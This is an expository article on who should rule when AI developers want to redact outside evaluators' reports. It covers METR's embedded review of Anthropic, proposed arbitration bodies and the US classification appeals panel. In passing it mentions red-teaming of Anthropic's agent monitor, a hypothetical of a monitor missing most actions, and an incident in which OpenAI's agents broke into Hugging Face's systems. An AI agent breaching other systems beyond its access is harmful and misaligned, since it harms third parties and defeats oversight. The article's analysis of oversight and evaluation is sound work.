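# Independent Arbiters for Disputes over Releasing AI Evaluation Findings

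## Who decides today what an AI evaluator may publish

A developer, the company that builds an AI model, holds most of the information about how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work. An evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests the model, or the developer's safety practices, and reports the findings. Until recently, most evaluators tested models by sending queries through an interface, which reveals little about how a company uses its newest models internally. In 2026 a few developers began to let evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an embedded assessment. Outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises.

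An evaluator who works this way sees a great deal of confidential material, and the developer normally keeps some power over the published report. A right to redact lets the developer remove specific words, figures or passages before publication. Editorial control goes further and lets the developer decide what the final report says, so it can have whole paragraphs rewritten or stop the report altogether.

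AI developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree about whether to cut a passage before publication. In some other fields, a neutral body settles such disagreements. A US panel can overrule government agencies that want to keep a document classified, and trained reviewers decide which results may leave the secure computer systems where researchers analyse confidential data. Similarly, an arbiter for AI evaluation would be a person or body, independent of both sides, that rules on whether a disputed passage appears. No such arbiter seems to be operating as of December 2026. Instead, individual developers and evaluators sign contracts with each other, and some of the terms became public during the year.

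### The November 2026 report on Anthropic

One of these contracts was between Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024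 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with the terms. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and could include a materiality statement, which tells readers whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In its statement, METR said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard to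 describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Readers can still see the part of the case that rests on Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that scores on this index have lately risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. A sceptic could accept all of these numbers and still believe the acceleration is fairly modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. He notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep the acceleration from going further. He would have liked fewer cuts, but accepts them if there would otherwise have been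 no report. Most people saw only the headline claim, which AP (2026) reported as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that the field is too young to rely on an expert's judgment without seeing the evidence, even if the expert is competent and can state its conclusion freely, as METR could. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment. The November report gives this argument some support. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. An outside economist or statistician might have interpreted the same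 data differently, but cannot examine what was redacted.

### Three kinds of disagreement

A developer may object to a passage because they think it is wrong, reveals a trade secret, or would help an attacker. Each objection takes different knowledge to settle.

Developers and evaluators already argue in public about correctness. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support it. Among other things, METR found that a survey of model use offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on the same day as the acceleration study. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's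 mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of that argument was over how to word the estimate of AI's speedup. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

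Readers can judge who was right about this without an arbiter, because METR can publish its view and Anthropic can publish a reply. But they can compare the two only if the figures are published. The 1.97 figure came from a private document, and the terms of the review would have allowed Anthropic to redact it. A developer's control over confidential information therefore affects disputes about correctness, even where the contract gives it no right to dictate conclusions.

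Trade secrets raise the narrower question of whether a competent rival would learn something new and useful from the passage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. The developer knows best what such information cost to produce and what it might be worth to a competitor, but it has an obvious reason to overstate that value. The evaluator has less reason to exaggerate, but may know little about what rival companies have already worked out.

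Anthropic treats information that malicious actors could use as a separate ground for withholding. Publishing it could harm people outside the company as well, so the evaluator will often share the concern. The possible harm may also shrink with time, because describing a weakness usually helps an attacker less once the developer has fixed it. A trade secret about a training method can keep its commercial value for much longer.

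A single passage can raise all of these objections. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Suppose a report on such a test said "the monitor missed this type of action in eight trials out of ten". The developer's engineers might reply that the trials were unrepresentative. Its lawyers might object that the sentence reveals how the monitor works, which competitors would like to know. Its security staff might add that anyone trying to evade the monitor would know where to begin. The evaluator might accept the security point and reject the other two, or offer to replace the figure with "most trials". If the contract simply lets the developer remove nonpublic information, the developer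 can cut the sentence without saying which objection it relies on.

A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can coincide with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Training compute is a likely example, because a competitor could use the figure for planning and an evaluator needs it to tell whether progress comes from better ideas or more hardware.

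Neither the developer nor the evaluator is neutral about what gets published. A developer worries about rivals and, as Charnock and colleagues note, may also fear reputational and legal damage from what an embedded team uncovers. It can easily avoid that damage by calling an embarrassing passage a secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, as Reuters points out, so a bad report would cost them more. An evaluator gains credibility from publishing evidence that others can check, and attention from a striking finding. But the developer chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite one back, so an evaluator may also accept a cut that it ought to contest.

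### What the developers promised and what they negotiated

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made promises that seemed to settle much of this in the evaluators' favour. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, then committed to employee-like access as well. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI's document, dated September 22, paired this independence with the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*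 (2026) describes a letter from evaluators, backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which listed what the companies would have to do first.

The promises leave much open to interpretation. A right to publish key findings is narrower than a right to publish the evidence for them. The November report on Anthropic would arguably satisfy the narrower right, because METR freely published its conclusions, though not most of its best evidence. The effect of OpenAI's wording likewise depends on who decides what is confidential.

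On October 13 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both developers had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The fear of leaks explains only part of what the companies asked for, because a company could adopt all of these measures against leaks by individuals and still leave the text of the report to the evaluator.

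Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the sources as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, their findings and what to publish. But it reserves the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it wanted approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

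These replies confirm more than they deny. Anthropic acknowledged a right to approve newcomers, which is effectively editorial control, and OpenAI acknowledged that it makes the cuts. Secondhand accounts conflict on whether evaluators may publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan writes that laboratories allow this under a contract seen by Reuters, while Radar Digital writes that certain contracts prevent it. The terms METR has made public fit Radar Digital's version better.

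Anthropic's statement about established evaluators also fits poorly with a METR review that appeared a week later. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the review's publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but altered no conclusion. The statement may well describe what Anthropic did in practice, but the contract allowed it to do much more. Readers of older METR reviews would have had to trust that Anthropic had shown restraint.

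The terms were changing by then. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing in Japanese, reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose engagement predated the announcement, said they expected different terms for future work. For the November assessment, Anthropic had a right to redact any nonpublic information instead of a veto, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had used that right.

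### Two other METR reports and their terms

METR had already tried other arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read nonpublic evidence about the risk of losing control of their AI agents. Then in August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Radar Digital describes the terms on which they published.

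| | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the report as a whole | The companies had no right to approve it | OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators then changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
| Power over nonpublic information | Each company could redact or anonymise its own | OpenAI could remove it |
| Leaving before publication | A company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its nonpublic information | No comparable term reported |
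| What the report discloses about cuts | METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant | The investigators identified certain exclusions and stated that nothing else relevant to their conclusions was missing |

The companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for review and approval. That seems right, although the companies still had considerable power at an earlier stage. According to METR, it first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which nonpublic evidence could go into the public one. So while they "had no editorial control", in METR's words, they could still limit much of the material METR had to work with.

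The pilot was weaker against silent withdrawal. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that any company could have left partway through for any reason. A fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing. Because METR was studying risk across the industry, leaving out a company might distort the findings more than leaving out a paragraph.

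The investigation at OpenAI raises a different difficulty. A redaction can leave a visible mark or a note that something was removed, but a change of emphasis leaves no trace. Revising a draft after comments is not improper, and taking a developer's corrections seriously often makes a report more accurate. The investigators also disclosed that they had made such changes, which many authors would not have done. But their assurance concerned missing information, so readers cannot learn from it whether a finding that once opened the report was moved to a later page.

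Both reports rely on the evaluator to judge whether the cuts matter. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR assured readers that, except where noted, no redacted information from any participating company was important to its conclusions. Such an assurance is useful when the evaluator has seen everything, but readers cannot check it. Even when an evaluator says that a cut does matter, as METR did in November, the passage stays out.

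### Nobody to rule on a disputed cut

Lawmakers have begun to require outside scrutiny of AI models but have not settled who decides what evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have qualified external evaluators test their models, and to an Illinois law that requires large developers to commission an annual independent audit. Each developer still negotiates publication rights with each evaluator, as Radar Digital notes. Charnock and colleagues want a narrow right of redaction, with editorial control left to the evaluator, but someone would still have to decide whether that right covers a particular sentence.

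According to METR's published summaries of its terms, the developer may redact passages, and METR may disclose that the developer did so and whether the cuts affected the findings. The summaries mention no third party who could review a redacted passage and decide whether the developer's reason for cutting it is valid. An unpublished contract might provide for one, but neither the accounts of the October talks nor the companies' replies mention such a clause.

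Public argument is a poor substitute for an independent arbiter. METR and Anthropic can publicly dispute the meaning of a survey, but they cannot publicly dispute whether a sentence contains a trade secret without printing the sentence. An evaluator who thinks a cut is unjustified can currently try to persuade the developer, publish with a note about what is missing, or decline to publish, but the developer can keep the passage out in every case.

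## Proposals for an arbiter in AI evaluation, and proposals that do without one

In autumn 2026, two groups of researchers published plans that would limit a developer's power over an evaluator's report. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose new bodies to settle disputes between developers and evaluators, including one whose decisions would be final and legally binding. Charnock and colleagues propose no such body and would rely on the evaluator's editorial control.

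### An authority for access and a panel for findings

Kalkar and colleagues describe independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. A separate oversight body would decide who qualifies as an IVO, and companies would pay into a pooled fund instead of hiring their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their scheme do not exist yet.

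Two of these institutions would handle disputes. The arbitration authority would be a neutral party that hears grievances between IVOs and companies. The skilled IVO panel would consist of one or more IVOs that took no part in the original evaluation, and it would give an independent opinion on a contested finding. The panel is adapted from a power of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require a regulated firm to have an outside expert review it at the firm's expense.

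Suppose an IVO is testing the system that a developer uses to monitor its AI agents. Before testing, the IVO records a plan with its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, and the oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. Midway, the evaluators discover that the monitor ignores some kinds of activity, so they ask for a month of raw agent logs. They record the request, the reason for it and what it would mean for the assessment. The developer objects that the logs contain customers' data and reveal how its agents work. It must then propose an alternative, perhaps a random sample of logs without the customer details. If the IVO thinks the sample is too small, the arbitration authority decides whether the sample is enough or the developer must hand over the full month of logs. Kalkar and colleagues want that decision to depend on what the evaluation needs, rather than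 on what the company prefers.

If the developer still refuses, or never kept the logs, the IVO reports what it could not assess and why. Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding it. This seems to be one of the more useful parts of the scheme, because an evaluator could do it without a new institution or a binding ruling.

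A dispute over a finding takes a different route. In the earlier example, where a monitor missed a type of action in eight trials out of ten, the developer can fix the monitor and have the IVO test it again, or it can dispute the result and give its reasons. If the developer argues that the trials were unrepresentative and the IVO disagrees, the skilled panel reviews the evidence and may carry out an additional assessment. Any remaining disagreement stays visible in the assessment record. Kalkar and colleagues call the panel's product an opinion and do not say that it can overturn the IVO's finding.

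The authority and the panel would each see only part of the report. Kalkar and colleagues propose a different version for each type of reader:

| Recipient | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The evaluated company and the oversight body | The full report and record, including confidential information |
| A regulator or court, where the company needs to take corrective action | The full report and record, under the same security standards as the IVO |
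| The arbitration authority or skilled IVO panel | The parts relevant to its case |
| A company that uses the developer's model | Findings about its own system, without the developer's trade secrets |
| Standards bodies, certification bodies and policymakers | Anonymous insights drawn from many evaluations |
| The public | A structured statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations, plus reporting based on the anonymous insights |

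A panel reviewing the monitor would therefore get the trial records and the disputed passage, but not unrelated findings, such as those about model training. This limits the damage from a leak, but it could lead to worse decisions if the passage only makes sense alongside evidence from elsewhere in the report. The authors do not say who would select the relevant parts.

### Where a dispute over redaction would go

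Now suppose the developer accepts the figure of eight out of ten but wants to keep it from the public on security grounds. The IVO already has all the evidence it asked for, so the two disagree only about whether to publish the finding.

The arbitration authority seems like a natural place to take a dispute over redaction, since it is a grievance between an IVO and a company, but Kalkar and colleagues only work out how the authority would handle requests for information. Their summary of roles also places the authority's work during the evaluation, while disputes over redaction usually start once there is a draft.

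The skilled panel does its work after the evaluation. Its members could judge whether the figure is accurate and, because they test AI monitors for a living, might also know what would help an attacker. They would probably know less about whether a rival could profit from a training method, and they could only offer an opinion. The oversight body would already have the full report, but the authors give it no procedure for deciding what the public may see.

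One of the scheme's principles does bear on the case, since it forbids companies to suppress or alter findings, including unfavourable ones. A developer could reply that it is leaving the finding (that the monitor is unreliable) intact and removing only a number that supports it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report show how much evidence a developer can remove without changing the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no tested consensus on how much protection proprietary information needs, and they leave disclosure rules to further research. They also expect standards bodies to develop best practices for resolving disputes, so one of those bodies might eventually assign disputes over redactions to the authority.

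In the meantime, the scheme would avoid many disputes over redaction by not publishing the evidence at all. The public statement would probably omit the figure of eight out of ten. The oversight body would see it, and perhaps a regulator would too, which is an improvement on a private contract between developer and evaluator. But outside researchers could have less to examine than METR gave them in November, even after Anthropic's cuts. That would strengthen Cotra's objection to relying on an expert's judgment without seeing the evidence.

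### The precedent in the Digital Services Act

Kalkar and colleagues compare their procedure for access disputes to the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms to study the risks the platforms pose to society. A national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base sends their request to the platform.

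Under paragraph 5, the platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can ask if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Paragraph 6 requires the platform to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

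The duty to propose an alternative would carry over well to redactions. A developer who objected to "eight trials out of ten" would have to offer wording it could accept, such as "most trials", and the two sides would then only need to argue about whether readers need the exact figure. Short deadlines would help too.

The Act offers less support for a neutral arbiter, because the same regulator sends the request and rules on the platform's objection. It is also a precedent for deciding what researchers may see, which has lower stakes than deciding what they may publish. A confidentiality agreement can still limit the harm if a regulator wrongly gives a researcher access to a trade secret, but publishing the secret can't be undone. An arbiter for redactions would need a test designed for the risk of irreversible disclosure.

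### Leaving the last word with the evaluator

Charnock and colleagues first consider how much an evaluator should publish. The options range from nothing, to a statement that the review took place, to a summary of its findings, to a detailed report with the supporting evidence. They recommend publishing detailed reports at least once a quarter, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

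Under the proposed arrangement, the developer would see each report before publication and have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions. The evaluator would keep editorial control and publish a materiality statement. The developer would separately publish which recommendations it accepts, how it plans to carry them out, and why it declines any others.

The narrower the right to redact, the more this protects the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits on redaction to those proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His proposal would let a company remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information could undo much of this protection, since almost any fact about how a leading developer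 trains its models is commercially sensitive to some degree.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, proposes a stricter standard in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks developers to let evaluators release both findings and evidence, with redactions only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process must also be time-limited, but the letter does not specify a limit or say whether redacted passages should become public later.

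Several of the Forum's other conditions would help an evaluator in a dispute. Evaluators could speak to the company's board promptly, without going through management. They would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue even if their conclusions were unflattering. Developers would host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. If two independent teams objected to the same cut, readers would have more reason to doubt that it was justified.

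The Forum represents one side of these negotiations. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and it is also one of four evaluators that OpenAI signed agreements with in November. But not all supporters of editorial control reject arbitration. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the arbitration scheme, signed the letter. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who helped write the plan without an arbiter, signed it too.

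One of OpenAI's November agreements comes close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly act against their developers' intentions, will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

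Under a stricter rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

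The summary does not make clear whether Apollo can refuse a redaction that OpenAI "requests", and therefore which of them has the final say. The quoted terms do not name anyone to decide whether a passage is really confidential. Charnock and colleagues' plan has the same ambiguity, since the developer requests redactions in one place and has a right to make them in another. They say that a developer who refuses a request for information should give the evaluator its reasons, but they do not say the same about redactions.

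When the two sides cannot agree, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator could publish the disagreement alongside the findings. For serious or unresolved concerns, they recommend that the evaluator go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, Charnock and colleagues would add a government body, to which the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report if the company's own governance had failed. They expect this last step to be difficult to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

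This route exists to get dangerous problems fixed, and it might do little to get a disputed passage published. A board could order the repair of a faulty monitor and still keep the evidence out of the report. A government could read that evidence and act on it without telling the public. But because the secrets belong to the company, its directors can agree to publish them, which an outside arbiter might not have the power to do. They might do so if they thought management was hiding something, but they also have to protect the company's commercial position, so evaluators should not count on their help.

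### The exit clause

Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of an evaluation's findings while still disclosing its purpose and dates. They present it as an option and do not recommend it. The argument for it is that a developer cannot know in advance what evaluators will find, and might give more of them access if it could keep the worst results private. The evaluators would still report to the developer, which could fix the problems they found.

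However, developers would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad. Readers would know that an evaluation had taken place, which is better than the silent withdrawal that METR's pilot allowed, but they could not tell whether the developer was hiding a serious danger or an unusually valuable trade secret. Charnock and colleagues also warn that merely stating that a review occurred could create a false sense of security if people took participation as a sign that the developer's practices were adequate.

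An exit clause would also weaken the evaluator in disputes over individual passages. A developer losing an argument about one paragraph could threaten to block the whole report, and a sensible evaluator might give up the paragraph to save the rest. An arbiter would not solve this, because the developer could respond to a ruling that a sentence must stay in by blocking the report. A contract could reduce the problem by making the clause expire before the developer sees the draft, but the clause would then be much less useful to the developer. Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers cannot block publication, which seems right for any assessment meant to inform the public.

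### Whether an arbiter would help the evaluator

An arbiter's effect depends on who makes the final decision without one. If the evaluator does, because the contract lets it reject any redaction outside the agreed grounds, an arbiter would mostly take power away from the evaluator. A developer whose request had been rejected could ask the arbiter to reconsider it, and the evaluator would have to defend text it could otherwise have published.

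The developer might only need to delay a report. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, so a dispute lasting a quarter could hold back a report until the model it described was outdated. The arbiter's approval could also make a cut to the report look justified, so readers might pay less attention when the evaluator said the missing evidence mattered.

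An arbiter looks much more useful if the developer makes the final decision on redactions, as it does under the terms METR has published. Agreeing on narrow grounds for redaction would change little if the developer alone decided when those grounds applied. An arbiter could ask the developer to show what a rival would learn from a particular sentence, and could restore the sentence if a rival would learn very little.

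Giving the evaluator the power to reject redactions would be simpler and faster than creating an arbiter. Developers have understandable reasons to resist this, because an evaluator is not neutral either and may misjudge what would help an attacker or a competitor. A developer might trust a neutral body more readily with that decision. Some evaluators might also welcome a second opinion before publishing a detail that could help someone break into a system.

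Neither arrangement helps an evaluator much if he is afraid to use it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing evaluations. In his satirical example, an evaluator worries that he will lose a job offer and the next invitation if his report is anything less than glowing.

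In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. They found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. They conclude that access has to come with control over publication and over whether the work can continue.

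An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill might be just as reluctant to go to arbitration as to reject a cut to their findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose to deal with this by preventing companies from choosing their evaluators. If today's contracts added an arbiter but still let companies choose, the boldest evaluators would probably use it most, though they may have less need of it than others.

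It should be possible to combine the two approaches. The evaluator could keep editorial control and the right to publish a materiality statement, and only the evaluator could take a disputed redaction to the arbiter. The arbiter could restore a passage but never remove one, so it would not become another editor of the report. The developer would lose some control compared with today's contracts, but a neutral body, rather than the evaluator, would still rule on its secrets.

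Proposals for a neutral body to rule on redactions are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation, funding and independence, because companies produce their own evaluations or select the outsiders who do. Kalkar and colleagues come closer by proposing an arbitration authority, but the only procedure they specify for it concerns access to information.

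## How the US classification appeals panel overrules agencies

Kalkar and colleagues do not explain how an arbiter would decide whether a passage should stay secret. The US government has dealt with a similar problem for decades, and since 1996 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has ruled on disputes over it. The panel can release information that an agency wants to keep classified, even if that agency has a vote on the panel.

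US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do to national security. The agency that classified a document usually has the main say in whether to release it, and agencies apply the standard differently. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for release and for the CIA to insist that it stay secret. Agencies also have reason to be cautious, because people will blame an official who approves a harmful release, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless document stays secret.

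President Bill Clinton created the panel through an executive order signed on April 17, 1995, and it first met in May 1996. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* page explains that because the government has to do some of its work out of citizens' sight, the classification system needs checks and balances to keep the public informed. Executive Order 13526 of December 2009 now governs the panel. Since the panel's powers come from the President and not from a statute, a later president could change or abolish it without Congress's approval.

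### What the panel can decide

Section 5.3 of the order lets the panel hear appeals from insiders and the public, and rule on agencies' requests to keep old records secret. The panel must also tell senior officials and the public how it decided the appeals. The detailed procedure is in Part 2003 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published as *The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Bylaws, Rules, and Appeal Procedures* (2012). ISOO, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system and supplies the panel's staff.

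An insider's appeal, which the order calls a classification challenge, comes from someone who already has permission to see the information. An intelligence analyst might think that a report she uses every day should not be secret. She has to challenge the classification inside her agency before she can go to the panel. A member of the public who wants to see a classified document can instead request a mandatory declassification review, which obliges the agency to examine the document and decide whether it still needs protection. The two routes have different deadlines:

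| | Insider's challenge | Public request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it | Someone authorised to hold the information | A person or organisation outside the agency |
| Agency's time to give a first answer | 120 days | One year |
| Agency's time to answer an internal appeal | 90 days | 180 days |
| Time to appeal to the panel after a refusal or a missed deadline | 60 days | 60 days |
| Appeals the panel received in fiscal 2024 | 1 | 34 |

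The only insider appeal came from the National Security Agency, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The panel agreed with the agency that the information was classified, but told it to mark in much finer detail which portions were classified.

The panel also rules on exemptions from automatic declassification, which involve no appellant. Records with permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, unless the agency has grounds to exempt them. The agency proposes an exemption, and the panel approves, denies or amends it. In fiscal 2024, for example, the panel approved a change to an exemption for a series of FBI files. One such decision can affect far more records than an appeal does, because it covers a whole category.

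### From an agency's refusal to a ruling

Suppose a historian wants to read a 1964 Air Force report on nuclear targeting. She asks the Air Force to review it, and the Air Force refuses to release it. She appeals within the Air Force and loses. She then has 60 days to write to the panel. If the Air Force had not answered her request within a year, she could have skipped the internal appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), an article on a legal research site, reports that agencies rarely answer within the year, so most requesters can go straight to the panel.

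The appellant's letter has to give enough detail for the staff to find the documents. The panel won't take the case if a lawsuit over the same information is pending, or if a court or the panel has reviewed the information in the past two years. ISOO's director, who serves as the panel's executive secretary, checks these conditions. If the appeal fails one of them, he must explain the problem to the appellant in writing.

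The staff then have 30 days to ask the Air Force for the records, and the Air Force has 60 days to send all of them, under a notice issued on August 17 (ISOO, 2026). If it cannot meet that deadline, it must explain why and say when it will send them. The staff put together an appeal file and may ask the historian and the Air Force to narrow the dispute. The historian might drop her request for two pages of technical appendices to get a quicker answer on the rest.

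Six members receive the relevant parts of the file. The Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the President's National Security Advisor each supply one. All must be senior federal officials with the necessary security clearances, and the President picks one of them as chair. A letter from ISCAP (2023) shows the National Security Council's member as chair. It also lists William Fischer as both the National Archives' member and, because he was ISOO's acting director, the executive secretary. In a system this small, the same official can supervise the preparation of a case and then vote on it.

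ISOO's staff host monthly meetings and prepare the ballots. Members can ask departments to send experts to brief them. At least five members must be present, and each has one vote. Most motions pass with a majority of the votes cast, but overruling an agency takes a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the agency. If all six attend and three vote to release the report, one votes against and two abstain, the Air Force's decision stands because the historian needs four votes.

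The Air Force belongs to the Department of Defense, so the department that wants to keep the report secret has one of the six votes. The CIA has no permanent seat, but its director may appoint a temporary member who votes on any case about information that originated with the CIA. The bylaws give no other agency this privilege. With seven members present, a reversal still takes four votes, so the other members can outvote the CIA.

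The panel can uphold the refusal, reverse it in whole or in part, or send the case back to the agency. If the panel reverses, the agency head has 60 days to ask the President to overrule it. The petition goes through the National Security Advisor, who also has a representative on the panel. The information stays classified until a final decision. The bylaws give the historian no similar route to the President if she loses. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes the panel's decisions as binding on the whole government and "appealable only to the President."

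The bylaws set deadlines for the historian and for the agency, but none for the panel to decide.

### How much the panel has released

The panel has overruled agencies since its early years. In 1998 it considered a September 1964 memorandum from the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy to President Lyndon Johnson about authorising the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. Defense agencies had refused to release its substance, but the panel released all of it.

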